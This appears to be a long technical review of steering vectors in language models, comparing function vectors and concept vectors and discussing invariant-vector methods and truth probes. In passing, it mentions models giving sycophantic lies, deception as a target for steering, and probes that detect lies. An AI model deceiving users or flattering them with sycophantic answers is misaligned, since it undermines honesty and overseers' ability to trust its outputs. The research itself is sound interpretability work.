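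The random control also has a flaw, which Pinier and colleagues acknowledge. It matched the number of heads removed but not their layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the 150 heads with the highest concept scores all lie in layers 22 to 39 of 80, and removing a thousand heads from around there may do more harm than removing a thousand from all over the model, regardless of what those heads represent. The comparison can also be wrong in the other direction. When they removed heads that attend to the one symbol that differs from the rest, accuracy with 30% of heads removed was 14 points higher than after random removal. Another problem is that removing a head meant setting its output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the head's average output a slightly more principled replacement, because zero has no special meaning to the model.

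### Detection followed by execution, or a backup

Opiełka and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a model would have both concept heads and function-vector heads. One is that concept heads detect the task and function-vector heads execute it. The researchers cite earlier work that found some internal features that respond whenever a text mentions capital cities, and others that become active just before the model names one. The other explanation is that concept heads are a partly redundant backup circuit that runs separately.

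The ablations count against the simplest version of each. An idle backup should cost nothing to remove while the main circuit is intact, and removing the concept heads did cost accuracy. A capable backup should also keep the model working once the main circuit is gone. But in Llama 3.1 70B, removing just 125 function-vector heads took accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, which is what guessing among the four options would give, and removing 800 took it to zero. (The correct word had to be the model's top choice out of its whole vocabulary, so the function-vector heads may also supply something needed to give any sensible answer at all.)

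Removing the concept heads was roughly half as harmful as removing the function-vector heads. If the function-vector heads relied entirely on the concept heads for information about the task, the two removals should have been about equally harmful. However, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of various sizes and families partially compensate for missing heads, so the loss after a removal can understate what a head normally contributes. The concept heads probably contribute without being indispensable, perhaps as one of several sources of information about the task.

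Another experiment by Pinier and colleagues distinguishes representing a pattern from using it. They removed the 130 heads in Llama 3.1 70B that attend most strongly to repeated symbols. These heads tend to have high concept scores and lie in similar layers to the concept heads, so they might have been building the abstract representation. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the remaining concept heads in later layers represented the pattern as consistently across formats as before, and a classifier could still identify it from their outputs every time. Similarly, the 2025 study had found correct concept vectors even when the answers were wrong.

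Other research also separates recognising a task from carrying it out, but assigns the roles differently. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) found recognition heads, which steer the model towards the set of possible labels, such as *positive* and *negative*, and other heads that pick the correct label. By their account, function vectors work because they resemble the output of the recognition heads. This would give function vectors the detection role that Opiełka and colleagues give to concept vectors. However, "recognition" is narrower here, since it means knowing which labels are allowed rather than having an abstract idea of the task.

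A better test would remove the concept heads and measure whether the function-vector heads' outputs change. They should change if the function-vector heads use information from the concept heads, but not if the concept heads are a separate backup. One could also remove the concept heads and then add a function vector by hand. Accuracy should recover if the concept heads only matter for producing that vector.

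*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with other heads, in Gemma 2 2B. The model had to continue patterns without examples. For the pattern ABA, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the vector added, removing seven heads thought to infer the rule lowered accuracy to 65% for ABA and made no difference for the pattern ABB. Removing nine heads that retrieve the answer lowered it to 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB. The function vector could largely replace the heads that infer the rule, but not those that retrieve the answer. Repeating the experiment with concept heads would help a lot in deciding between the two hypotheses.

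### Heads that name the task

Another way to find a representation shared between prompts is to look for heads whose output describes the task in words. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated each head's output into the tokens it most promotes. For a prompt that asks for the opposite of *push*, some heads promote *opposite* and *reverse* rather than the answer. Yang, Li and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a given task and style of prompt if, on at least 10% of the prompts, its top ten tokens include a word from a list of words that describe the task.

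Yang and colleagues compared instructions with worked examples. Davidson and colleagues had found mostly different function-vector heads for these two prompt styles, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for both. The heads' outputs were also similar. When Yang and colleagues recorded the average outputs on one style of prompt, scaled them up and patched them into a bare query, the effect was about the same whichever style the outputs came from. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have this effect.

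Patching these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Scaling them up also made more of the later "retrieval heads" produce the correct answer, and it corrected the model's answers to some prompts it had got wrong. These results are much closer to direct evidence for detection followed by execution than anything available for concept heads. In a less artificial setting, moderately scaling up the "Python" heads made the model complete JavaScript problems in Python 90% of the time, although stronger scaling made it repeat the word *Python*.

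Lexical task heads, which are largely different from function-vector heads, affect the answer and remain similar between prompting styles. Heads can therefore be similar across formats without having a low causal effect. The wide range from 10% to 90% means that they are only part of the mechanism, and for some tasks a small part. The criterion is also loose, depends on a list of words that someone has to choose, and may not suit tasks without a short name. Deceiving by leaving something out, for example, would be harder to capture in a few tokens than "antonym".

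It is unclear how these heads relate to concept heads. Yang and colleagues select heads separately for each task, while the concept score selects heads that distinguish all seven concepts at once. Opiełka and colleagues note that the score may miss heads specific to a single concept, and some lexical task heads could be among those. Others could be concept heads, since one head in Llama promotes *cities* for capitals and *companies* for manufacturers. Yang and colleagues compared their heads only with function-vector heads. They varied the prompting style but did not test the change from open-ended to multiple-choice questions, which affects function vectors most.

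## The direct comparison in steering

A vector that stays the same across formats is only useful for control if adding it changes what the model does. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by steering their four models with function vectors and concept vectors. They advise using function vectors when the prompts match and concept vectors when steering has to keep working after the prompts change.

### Prompts with two competing tasks

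Each test prompt gives three examples of one concept, then two of translation from English to French, then a query. Opiełka and colleagues give this one on their poster:

*rich → poor, pretty → ugly, funny → boring, fast → rapide, strong → fort, start → ?*

The model can go back to the antonyms and answer *end*, or carry on translating, which models tend to do without steering. The aim was to steer them back to the first concept, which varied, while the second task was always translation into French.

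For each concept, the researchers made three vectors of each kind, from open-ended English, open-ended French and English multiple-choice prompts. The vectors from open-ended English count as in distribution, because the test prompts are open-ended and present the concept in English. The other two count as out of distribution. The researchers steered with each vector and measured the change in the probability of the target answer:

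ΔP = P(target, steered) − P(target, not steered)

The target is the English word that continues the first concept, and they averaged ΔP over 100 prompts per concept.

When the vectors came from open-ended English prompts, function vectors produced the largest gains, and concept vectors helped less. When the vectors came from French or multiple-choice prompts, the gains from function vectors often shrank, especially for multiple choice, and held up only for some concepts and models. Concept vectors kept a positive effect more often than function vectors did.

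### The opposite of *salty*

One antonym prompt ends with the query *salty*. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B assigns 49% probability to *sa*, the start of the French word for salty, and 2% to *sweet*. The table shows the tokens whose probability each vector raised most, in percentage points.

| Vector from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | *sweet* +56, *fresh* +16, *bland* +6 | *sweet* +49, *fresh* +8, *bland* +3 |
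| Open-ended French | *su* +31, *dou* +27, *frais* +5, *fade* +5 | *sweet* +54, *fresh* +9, *bland* +3 |
| Multiple choice | *(* +53, *A* +1 | *sweet* +35, *fresh* +12, *bland* +4 |

In the first row, both vectors work as intended. The function vector raises *sweet* from 2% to 58%, and the concept vector raises it to 51%.

In the second row, the function vector produces pieces of French words. *Su* and *dou* are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, both meaning sweet, while *frais* means fresh and *fade* means bland. So the concept transferred, but the model gives opposites of *salty* in the wrong language. This counts as a failure because ΔP measures only the English answer. Opiełka and colleagues describe function vectors as equivariant, meaning their effect changes with the format they came from, and concept vectors as closer to invariant.

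In the third row, the function vector's top tokens no longer include any antonyms, and nearly all the gain goes to an opening bracket. This is a little odd, because the multiple-choice prompts already end with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. Perhaps the vector carries something like "answer in the form *(a)*", and the model starts writing that answer from the bracket.

The bracket is also hard to reconcile with the patching results, in which multiple-choice outputs helped the same model answer open-ended English prompts. But patching replaces one head's output at its normal size, while here the researchers added the outputs of five heads at a strength of 10. If those outputs have a small concept part and a large format part, the format part may determine the answer at high strength. A lower strength might have produced some antonyms.

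The concept vectors promote the same English words in all three rows. The vector from multiple choice loses slightly less than a third of its effect on *sweet*, so it isn't fully invariant either. This is only one query, and the researchers also tuned the steering on antonyms.

### Measuring consistency

To compare the vectors' consistency separately from their strength, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They steered the model once with the in-distribution vector and once with an out-of-distribution vector, and compared the two predictions for the next token:

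D = Σₓ p_out(x) · ln [p_out(x) / p_in(x)]

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. D is 0 if the two vectors lead to identical predictions, and it grows as the predictions diverge. In this example with invented numbers, the first row shows the result for the in-distribution vector, and the other rows show possible results for an out-of-distribution vector.

| Prediction | *sweet* | French antonym | Bracket | Other | D |
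|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.34 | – |
| Similar answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Wrong language | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| Wrong format | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 2.13 |

*Sweet* loses the same amount of probability in the last two rows, but the bracket adds a larger penalty because the in-distribution vector had made it so unlikely. The measure most heavily penalizes tokens that gain probability after having almost none under that vector.

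For each concept and each kind of vector, the researchers took the five layers where the in-distribution vector worked best and averaged D over those layers and the prompts. D was lower for concept vectors in all four models, and the gap was wider for vectors from multiple choice than for those from French.

D partly depends on a vector's strength. A vector that does nothing would score a perfect 0, because it leaves the model's prediction unchanged whatever format the vector came from. Concept vectors had smaller effects in distribution, which may account for some of their lower divergence. It can't explain the *salty* example, where the two kinds were about equally strong in distribution and only the function vector's answer changed. A fairer comparison would first adjust the strengths until both kinds had the same in-distribution effect.

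### French as a side effect, and the Spanish variant

The French antonyms of *salty* were part of a broader pattern. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts substantially raised the probability of the French version of the answer, while concept vectors left it almost unchanged. The effect was negligible in the smaller models.

Function vectors from *Spanish* prompts pushed the models towards French almost as much. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that these vectors carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language, and nothing specific to French. The last two examples in the ambiguous prompts end in French, so a general push towards a foreign language would come out as French. The word-translation experiments of Laiyk and colleagues support the conclusion that the signal is general. When they added a translation vector from a single language pair to a Llama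 model, the tokens that gained most for the word *password* included its Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations.

The competing task is always translation into French. This makes the test harder for function vectors than it might otherwise be, because the foreign-language part of a vector from French prompts pulls in the same direction as the competing task. The same vectors might lose less if the competing task were something like forming plurals.

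In a variant of the experiment, the concept examples are in Spanish and the competing task is translation from Spanish to English. One prompt contains *final → inicial*, *inmaduro → madura* and *norte → sur*, then two translations, then the query *vivo* (alive), for which the target is *muerto* (dead). The in-distribution vectors now come from Spanish prompts, and the out-of-distribution vectors come from English and multiple-choice prompts.

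The effects were smaller for both kinds of vector, but the pattern was similar, and concept vectors again had the lower divergence. Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym rather than the English antonym or the English translation. If they had carried a signal for English, it would have favoured both wrong answers. The researchers infer that a concept vector strengthens the tendency to give the antonym, while the prompt determines the language. This is probably the best evidence that concept vectors represent a concept separately from its language.

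### Amplifying a task and starting one

Concept vectors have almost no effect on a query with no examples. In this setting, Opiełka and colleagues reported results in 2025 of about 50% with function vectors and 14% with concept vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% and 2% for the 70B model. Todd and colleagues had earlier used function vectors to raise the largest Llama 2 model's accuracy on such queries from 8.2% to 83.8%, averaged over six tasks.

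Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only amplify one that is already in the prompt. In the ambiguous prompts, three examples already demonstrate the antonym task, and the concept vector helps the model produce an antonym rather than a translation. A bare query contains no examples of the task, so the concept vector has nothing to amplify.

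Part of this contrast could come from how likely the answer was before steering. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of an answer by a fixed factor. In the *salty* example, the concept vector from English raised *sweet* from 2% to 51%, which multiplies its odds by about 51. If *sweet* had started at 0.01%, the same factor would have raised it to only 0.5%. A vector could therefore multiply the odds equally in both settings and appear to fail in one. However, the function vector multiplied the odds by about 68, which is not much more, and function vectors do work on bare queries. They probably supply something that concept vectors lack, though this comparison is rough because it uses only one query.

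The distinction also fits the ablations by Pinier and colleagues, in which removing concept heads lowered accuracy on prompts with solved examples. These heads seem to matter when the prompt already contains a task, which is also when their vectors can steer the model.

It is unknown how much of a task the prompt must contain for the vector to work. Researchers could vary the number of antonym examples from none to three, or give the model five translation pairs and no antonyms. If the antonym vector succeeded with only translation pairs, worked examples of any task might be enough. If it failed, the amplification explanation would look much stronger.

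The limit doesn't necessarily apply to every abstract vector. The lexical task heads that Yang, Li and colleagues found are similar across prompting styles and can still help with a bare query. But a developer who follows the advice to use concept vectors for robustness needs to know that her prompts will already contain the concept. If the vector has to introduce the behaviour itself, the advice doesn't apply, even if the prompts are shifted.

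### The shifts the experiment covers

The researchers changed the prompts they extracted the vectors from and kept the type of test prompt fixed. But a developer usually computes one vector, and then the inputs change. The table shows which combinations the researchers measured.

| Vector from | Used on English word pairs | Used on Spanish word pairs | Used on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | Matched | Shifted | Not tested |
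| Open-ended French | Shifted | Not tested | Not tested |
| Open-ended Spanish | Only the bias towards French | Matched | Not tested |
| Multiple choice | Shifted | Shifted | Not tested |

Every vector was tested on the same prompts, so differences in ΔP can't come from one test being easier than another. But no vector was used on a multiple-choice question, and the patching results suggest that transfer to that format is harder. The experiment therefore supports the advice for vectors computed on quizzes and used in open-ended text, but not for the reverse.

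The formats were not new to the concept heads, either, because the researchers had chosen those heads for their similar outputs across the same formats that the steering vectors came from. Concept vectors are therefore robust to shifts that the researchers anticipated when choosing the heads. An unfamiliar format, such as a long conversation, would be a harder test of the claim that concept vectors are more reliable out of distribution.

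### How the researchers tuned the vectors

Every result depends on two settings, the number of heads K and the strength α. Opiełka and colleagues tried six values of K and five of α on antonym prompts, and for each model kept the pair with the largest average effect across all three formats. The chosen strength was 15 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 10 for the other three models.

They tuned on antonyms, so the results for the other concepts are better evidence of how the vectors would do on a new one. They also averaged over formats, so they didn't optimise either kind of vector for matched prompts alone. A developer who expects no shift would tune only on matched prompts, and her function vector might well do better than the ones in the experiment. The advice to use function vectors in that case is probably safe, and their advantage may be larger than the experiment shows.

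The advice is less certain for shifted prompts because of how the strength was tuned. The researchers had examples of every format when they picked it, but someone facing an unknown shift would not. They also list only one K and one α per model, apparently for both kinds of vector, though the two kinds may need different settings. In the 2025 study, function vectors worked best at a strength of 1 and concept vectors at 10, but those strengths aren't directly comparable because the function vectors summed 20 or 100 heads. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the chosen strength was the highest the researchers tried, so the best value may be higher.

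The 2025 study also casts some doubt on the multiple-choice result. Its test prompts had ten examples, with antonyms and translations mixed at random. Function vectors again did better when they came from English prompts, and concept vectors when they came from French ones. But when they came from multiple-choice prompts, both kinds did little better than no steering. Opiełka and colleagues suggested at the time that a cosine of 0.8 between two concept vectors was enough for them to steer equally well, but 0.7 was not.

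In the later experiment, concept vectors from multiple choice kept much more of their effect than in the earlier one. The researchers had chosen the heads using seven concepts instead of three, and had also changed the number of heads and the test prompts, so any of these changes could explain the difference. Concept vectors had an advantage after a change of language in both versions, but after a change of question type only in the second, so the question-type result is a weaker basis for advice.

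### Function vectors across languages

No one seems to have independently replicated the ambiguous-prompt experiment yet. The closest follow-up is the ablation study by Pinier and colleagues, which shares several authors with the original work and involves no steering. But another group has tested function vectors across languages, and its results look much more favorable to them.

In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models identify the emotions in a sentence, such as fear or joy. They computed a function vector from examples in one language and added it to prompts in another. These prompts listed the possible emotions but gave no examples. The scores for Qwen3-8B are F1 scores, which combine the share of the true emotions that the model finds with the share of its answers that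 are right.

| Test language | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 50.5 to 54.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 41.3 to 44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.3 to 44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 60.3 to 62.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 70.7 to 72.4 |

The language of the examples used to make the vector hardly mattered. In a harder version, the prompts also listed irrelevant labels such as colours and nations, and the score for English without a vector fell to 0.6. A vector from English examples raised it to 48.6, and one from Spanish examples raised it to 50.2. The cosine similarity between vectors from different languages was 0.94 to 0.96 in this model and 0.85 to 0.93 in a Llama model.

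These results conflict less with the French antonyms than they seem to. A model that has to choose from a short list of emotions has little chance to answer in the wrong language, so a foreign-language signal in the vector would do little harm. With the ambiguous prompts, by contrast, the problem was that the model answered in the wrong language. The type of question also stayed the same throughout, as it did when Nadaf found that vectors for word tasks lost little across rewordings.

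Xue and colleagues also provide some evidence that function vectors are mainly useful for starting a task. Without examples in the prompt, the vectors raised scores by 14 to 27 points. With five examples, adding a vector still helped in 21 of the 25 language combinations. But the median gain was only 1.6 points, although this may be because the model had less room to improve.

The best kind of vector can also depend on the kind of answer. Yang and colleagues found that vectors from their recognition heads were crucial for classification with fixed labels, while vectors from the heads that pick the correct label worked better for open-ended generation. So the rule "use concept vectors for robustness" is too broad. When the input changes only in language and the set of answers stays fixed, a function vector may be robust enough, and it can also get the model to start the task.

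### Consistency and the size of the effect

Opiełka and colleagues write that their main finding is about consistency, not absolute performance. But someone choosing a vector may be better off with a large effect that sometimes fails than with a small one that never varies.

Let F and C be the average gains from a function vector and a concept vector, and let s be the share of prompts that are shifted. The concept vector gives the larger average gain when

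s > (F_in − C_in) / [(F_in − C_in) + (C_out − F_out)]

This assumes that each kind of vector is better in its own setting. In the *salty* example, the gains in distribution are 0.56 for the specific vector and 0.49 for the concept vector. With vectors from multiple choice, the gains are about 0 and 0.35, respectively. The threshold is then 0.07/0.42, or one in six, so a developer would prefer the concept vector even if only a fifth of her prompts were shifted.

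Now suppose that the gains are 0.50 and 0.20 in distribution, and 0.04 and 0.10 out of distribution. The concept vector is still far more consistent, but the threshold rises to 0.30/0.36, or five in six. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern the researchers describe, in which concept vectors give smaller but more consistent gains. Their advice can be right in one application and wrong in another with the same pattern, so a developer needs to measure the gains on her own prompts.

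An average may also be the wrong criterion if one kind of failure is much worse than another. Steering can fail by replacing the answer with a bracket or by leaving the model's usual answer in place, and ΔP is the same for both if the target gains the same amount.

This evidence comes from relations between single words in four models, scored on one step of output. Nobody has compared the two kinds of vector on a trait such as honesty, where many replies are acceptable and a reply runs to hundreds of tokens. The experiment also did not measure whether the text stays fluent at strengths of 10 or 15. The advice is a reasonable starting point for word tasks when the prompts already contain the concept, but it is an untested hypothesis for behaviour in conversation.

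## Building an invariant vector from several contexts

A developer can look for an abstract vector by scoring attention heads for consistency. Another way is to compute an ordinary mean-difference vector in each of several contexts and combine them, hoping that only the shared part remains. This method needs no access to individual heads and applies to honesty as easily as to antonyms.

### A toy model

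An illustration with invented numbers shows how much one could gain. Suppose the vector from context e is

v_e = c + f_e

Here c is the part that every context shares, with length 1, and f_e is a part peculiar to context e, with length 2. All these parts are at right angles to each other. Suppose also that steering with a vector u of length 1 has this effect in context e:

effect = u · (c + f_e)

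The developer has vectors from quizzes, emails, summaries and stories, and wants to steer the model in conversation. Scaled to length 1, the quiz vector is (c + f₁)/√5. Its effect is (1 + 4)/√5 = 2.24 in quizzes and 1/√5 = 0.45 anywhere else. The average of the four vectors is c + (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)/4, which has length √2. When it is also scaled to length 1, its effect is 2/√2 = 1.41 in each of the four contexts and 1/√2 = 0.71 in a new one, such as conversation.

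| Vector | Effect in the four contexts | Effect in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| Quizzes only | 2.24 in quizzes, 0.45 in the others | 0.45 |
| Average of four | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Pure c | 1 | 1 |

The average over n contexts has an effect of √(1 + 4/n) in those contexts and 1/√(1 + 4/n) in new ones. With sixteen contexts, these effects are 1.12 and 0.89. The average therefore approaches c slowly, and its effect in the original contexts weakens as n grows.

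But averaging shrinks only the parts that vary between contexts. Suppose all the contexts are in English, and each vector also contains an English part g of length 2. As the developer averages over more English contexts, the result approaches c + g, whose effect in a French conversation is 0.45, no better than the quiz vector's.

### Choosing by the worst context

An average can do well overall and still fail badly in one context. To guard against this, the developer can look for the vector whose weakest result is best:

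u* = arg max_u min_e effect_e(u), with u of length 1

In the toy model, this gives the average again. It also ranks the average above pure c (1.41 versus 1), although c does better in new contexts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proves a related result for predictors. Under mild conditions, training for the worst context amounts to training on some weighted average of the contexts. Changing the weights can protect a neglected context, but it can't remove a feature that all the contexts contain.

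The objective does suit shifts in which the application prompts are a new mixture of groups the developer already has, as Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*. For new kinds of prompt, the developer could leave one context out when building the vector, then test the vector on it. In the toy model, an average of three contexts scores 0.65 in the fourth, compared with 1 for c, so c would do better on this test. But the test can't detect the English part if the held-out context is also in English.

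### Projecting out format directions

The developer can also remove the context parts directly. If b₁, b₂ and so on are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other, that carry the format, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − Σᵢ (v · bᵢ) bᵢ

If she knows f₁ to f₄ in the toy model, this recovers c exactly, but finding them is difficult. Projecting out differences between the context vectors, such as v₁ − v₂ = f₁ − f₂, leaves the average unchanged because it is already at right angles to all of them.

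Prompts about other concepts in the same format could reveal the format's direction. This may work for function vectors, which still contain the format, but the format mostly cancels in a mean-difference vector. f₁ then contains whatever distinguishes honest from deceptive answers only in quizzes, and quizzes about other concepts may not contain it. Projection can also remove part of the concept if the two directions overlap. It can only remove directions someone has identified, so the English-specific part stays if every prompt was in English.

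### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a more ambitious method, which looks for features whose relation to the answer is the same in every context. It has a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which predicts the answer from them. With Rᵉ for the error in context e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every context e

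In their worked example, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. The noise in X₁ and Y has a variance of 10 in one context and 20 in the other. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y in each.

| Inputs used | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the rule based on X₁ alone stays the same across contexts. It is much less accurate in the original contexts, with a mean squared error of 10 instead of 0.91 in the first. But it still works if something sets X₂ to a million, which would make the other two rules wildly inaccurate. So predictors have the same tradeoff as the vectors in the toy model, between performing well in the original contexts and staying reliable in new ones.

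The method needs many contexts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear model, the method finds the best invariant predictor if the training contexts outnumber the dimensions of the context-specific features. Otherwise, the method relies on those features. This can happen in the toy model, where the average has an effect of 1.41 in all four contexts, so it looks as invariant as c and has a larger effect. Four contexts are not enough because each one has its own direction.

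*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that several predictors can be truly invariant, and that the one that does best on the training contexts can do poorly in new ones. Lopez-Paz, who helped invent invariant risk minimization, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that there was limited evidence that it beats ordinary training. He also calls the lack of a recipe for choosing contexts a central obstacle.

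The method produces a predictor, but a developer could use it to train a classifier for honesty and then use the classifier's weights as a steering vector. However, a direction that predicts honesty in every context might not *cause* honesty in any of them.

### Averages over languages

Several experiments in 2026 averaged vectors across languages, which sometimes helped. *SteerEval* (2026) improved automatic scoring of summaries by using vectors that shift a model's activations from other languages towards English. For Russian and Turkish, a vector from the language itself made the scoring worse, while a single vector averaged across languages improved it. Averaging may have removed noise specific to each language. Because the average included all the languages, the result is stronger evidence that averaging helps in contexts the developer already has than in new ones.

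*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) left the target language out of the average. For each kind of figurative language, it compared the average vector from the other languages with a control, the average of those same languages' vectors for the *other* kinds. If averaging isolates the intended concept, the control should do worse. It did in Qwen models, but in Llama and Ministral models the two worked about equally well. In those models, the average may have captured a general push towards figurative writing, because averaging keeps whatever the contexts have in common, which can be broader than the intended concept.

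For refusal, activations from one language may be enough to build the vector. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used only English activations to restore safe behaviour in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also reports two kinds of failure: there was little to gain when the unsteered baseline was below 15%, and the vector had the opposite of the intended effect when the baseline was above 60%. So even when the direction carries over between languages, the result can depend on how the model behaved before steering.

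### Truth across negation and tasks

Truth is a harder test, and closer to what the developer with the deception vector needs. Most research on it involves training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true. The probe's direction can then serve as a control vector.

Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. One, t_G, marks truth in general, and the other, t_P, reverses when the statement contains a negation. In simplified form, the difference between true and false statements is

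- affirmative: t_G + t_P
- negated: t_G − t_P

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, its result on negated statements is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is negative when t_P is longer. The probe then labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Averaging over both kinds of statement leaves exactly t_G. Two contexts are enough here because their context parts are opposites and cancel completely.

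According to a summary of *Truth is Universal* on the forum LessWrong, a classifier based on the two directions detected lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A commenter asked whether t_G might be a combination of narrower features, in which case it could fail on, say, French text. According to the reply, the experiments can't rule this out.

The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for affirmative statements is almost perfect from layer 4, but gets negated statements almost entirely backwards up to layer 10. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. Their shares are equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, and t_G dominates in later layers. For arithmetic and for counting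 over longer lists, truth became readable only in later layers. An abstract direction may therefore exist in a model but be hard to find at the layer being used.

Differences between tasks are a bigger obstacle to an invariant vector than negation is. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets to tell whether a model had answered correctly. Probes trained on one general-knowledge dataset worked on the others, but mathematics and biology stayed separate. Neither a probe trained on six datasets nor the best weighted combination of the six individual probes worked well on the seventh. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports a similar separation in five models, where the cosine between any two of the three task directions was at most 0.31.

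Low cosines alone are weak evidence. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations in Llama-3.3-70B vary mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, while an ordinary cosine counts all of them equally. A cosine that weights dimensions by how much the activations vary explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But Azizian and colleagues also measured transfer directly, so their negative result doesn't depend on cosines.

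In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on over 40 datasets and were more optimistic. The toy model and the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that six datasets may be too few.

Ying and colleagues propose that general and specific truth directions exist side by side, which would reconcile these findings. Their probes transferred well between five types of truth, including factual, logical and fictional truth, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, which the researchers take as proof that a general direction exists.

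The toy model gives reason for caution about that inference. If c is removed, so that the contexts share nothing, the average of the four vectors still has an effect of 1 in each of its own contexts and 0 in any new one. A vector can therefore succeed on every domain used for training and still be only a combination of specific directions. Testing it on a domain left out of training would better show whether the domains share anything.

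### Whether the shared part drives behaviour

The toy model also assumes that the language model's behaviour responds to c as readily as to f_e. The concept-vector results give reason to doubt this assumption, since concept vectors hardly change the answer to a query without examples. We can relax it by writing the effect as u · (kc + f_e), where k is how strongly behaviour responds to the shared part. With k = 0.2, pure c still has the largest effect in new contexts, but that effect is only 0.2. With k = 0, pure c has no effect there, even though it represents the concept perfectly.

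Ying and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a probe on all domains together to get a general direction. To get specific ones, they projected general directions out of the activations and trained probes on what was left, one domain at a time. These probes worked in their own domain and were near chance elsewhere. The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured

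log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, but the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

This is the most direct evidence against the assumption, but it is limited. The effects are small, and the factual questions resemble the domains that many of the specific directions came from, so the test partly favored them. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of direction in domains that neither came from.

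The value of k may also depend on the prompt. Perhaps it is substantial when the prompt contains examples of the task, where concept vectors work, and close to zero for a query without examples.

### Why behaviour cannot single out one vector

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that judging a vector only by its effect can never establish which vector is the right one. A developer may still have reason to judge vectors this way, and ignore what they represent, if the shared part need not drive behaviour.

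For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's outputs is approximately linear:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ is the list of output scores without steering, one per token in the vocabulary, and J is the matrix that turns a small change in activations into a change in those scores. Let v₀ be any vector with Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors with Jv₀ = 0 form the null space of J. If it contains anything besides zero, infinitely many vectors steer identically. For example, if J keeps only the first two of three coordinates, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) are indistinguishable.

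The proof is correct for the linear approximation, but it doesn't show how large the null space of J is in a real model. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated its size from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and found about 60 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the activations, including changes that never occur naturally. Also, if they recorded one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could not have shown more than 199 active dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the null space of the activations and that of J.

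In their main test, they added a random vector at right angles to v and compared the outputs. Scores for traits such as formality and truthfulness differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average, which they count as negligible. But the random vectors had length 1, and the paper doesn't report the length of v. If v had length 10, adding a random vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so similar results would be unsurprising.

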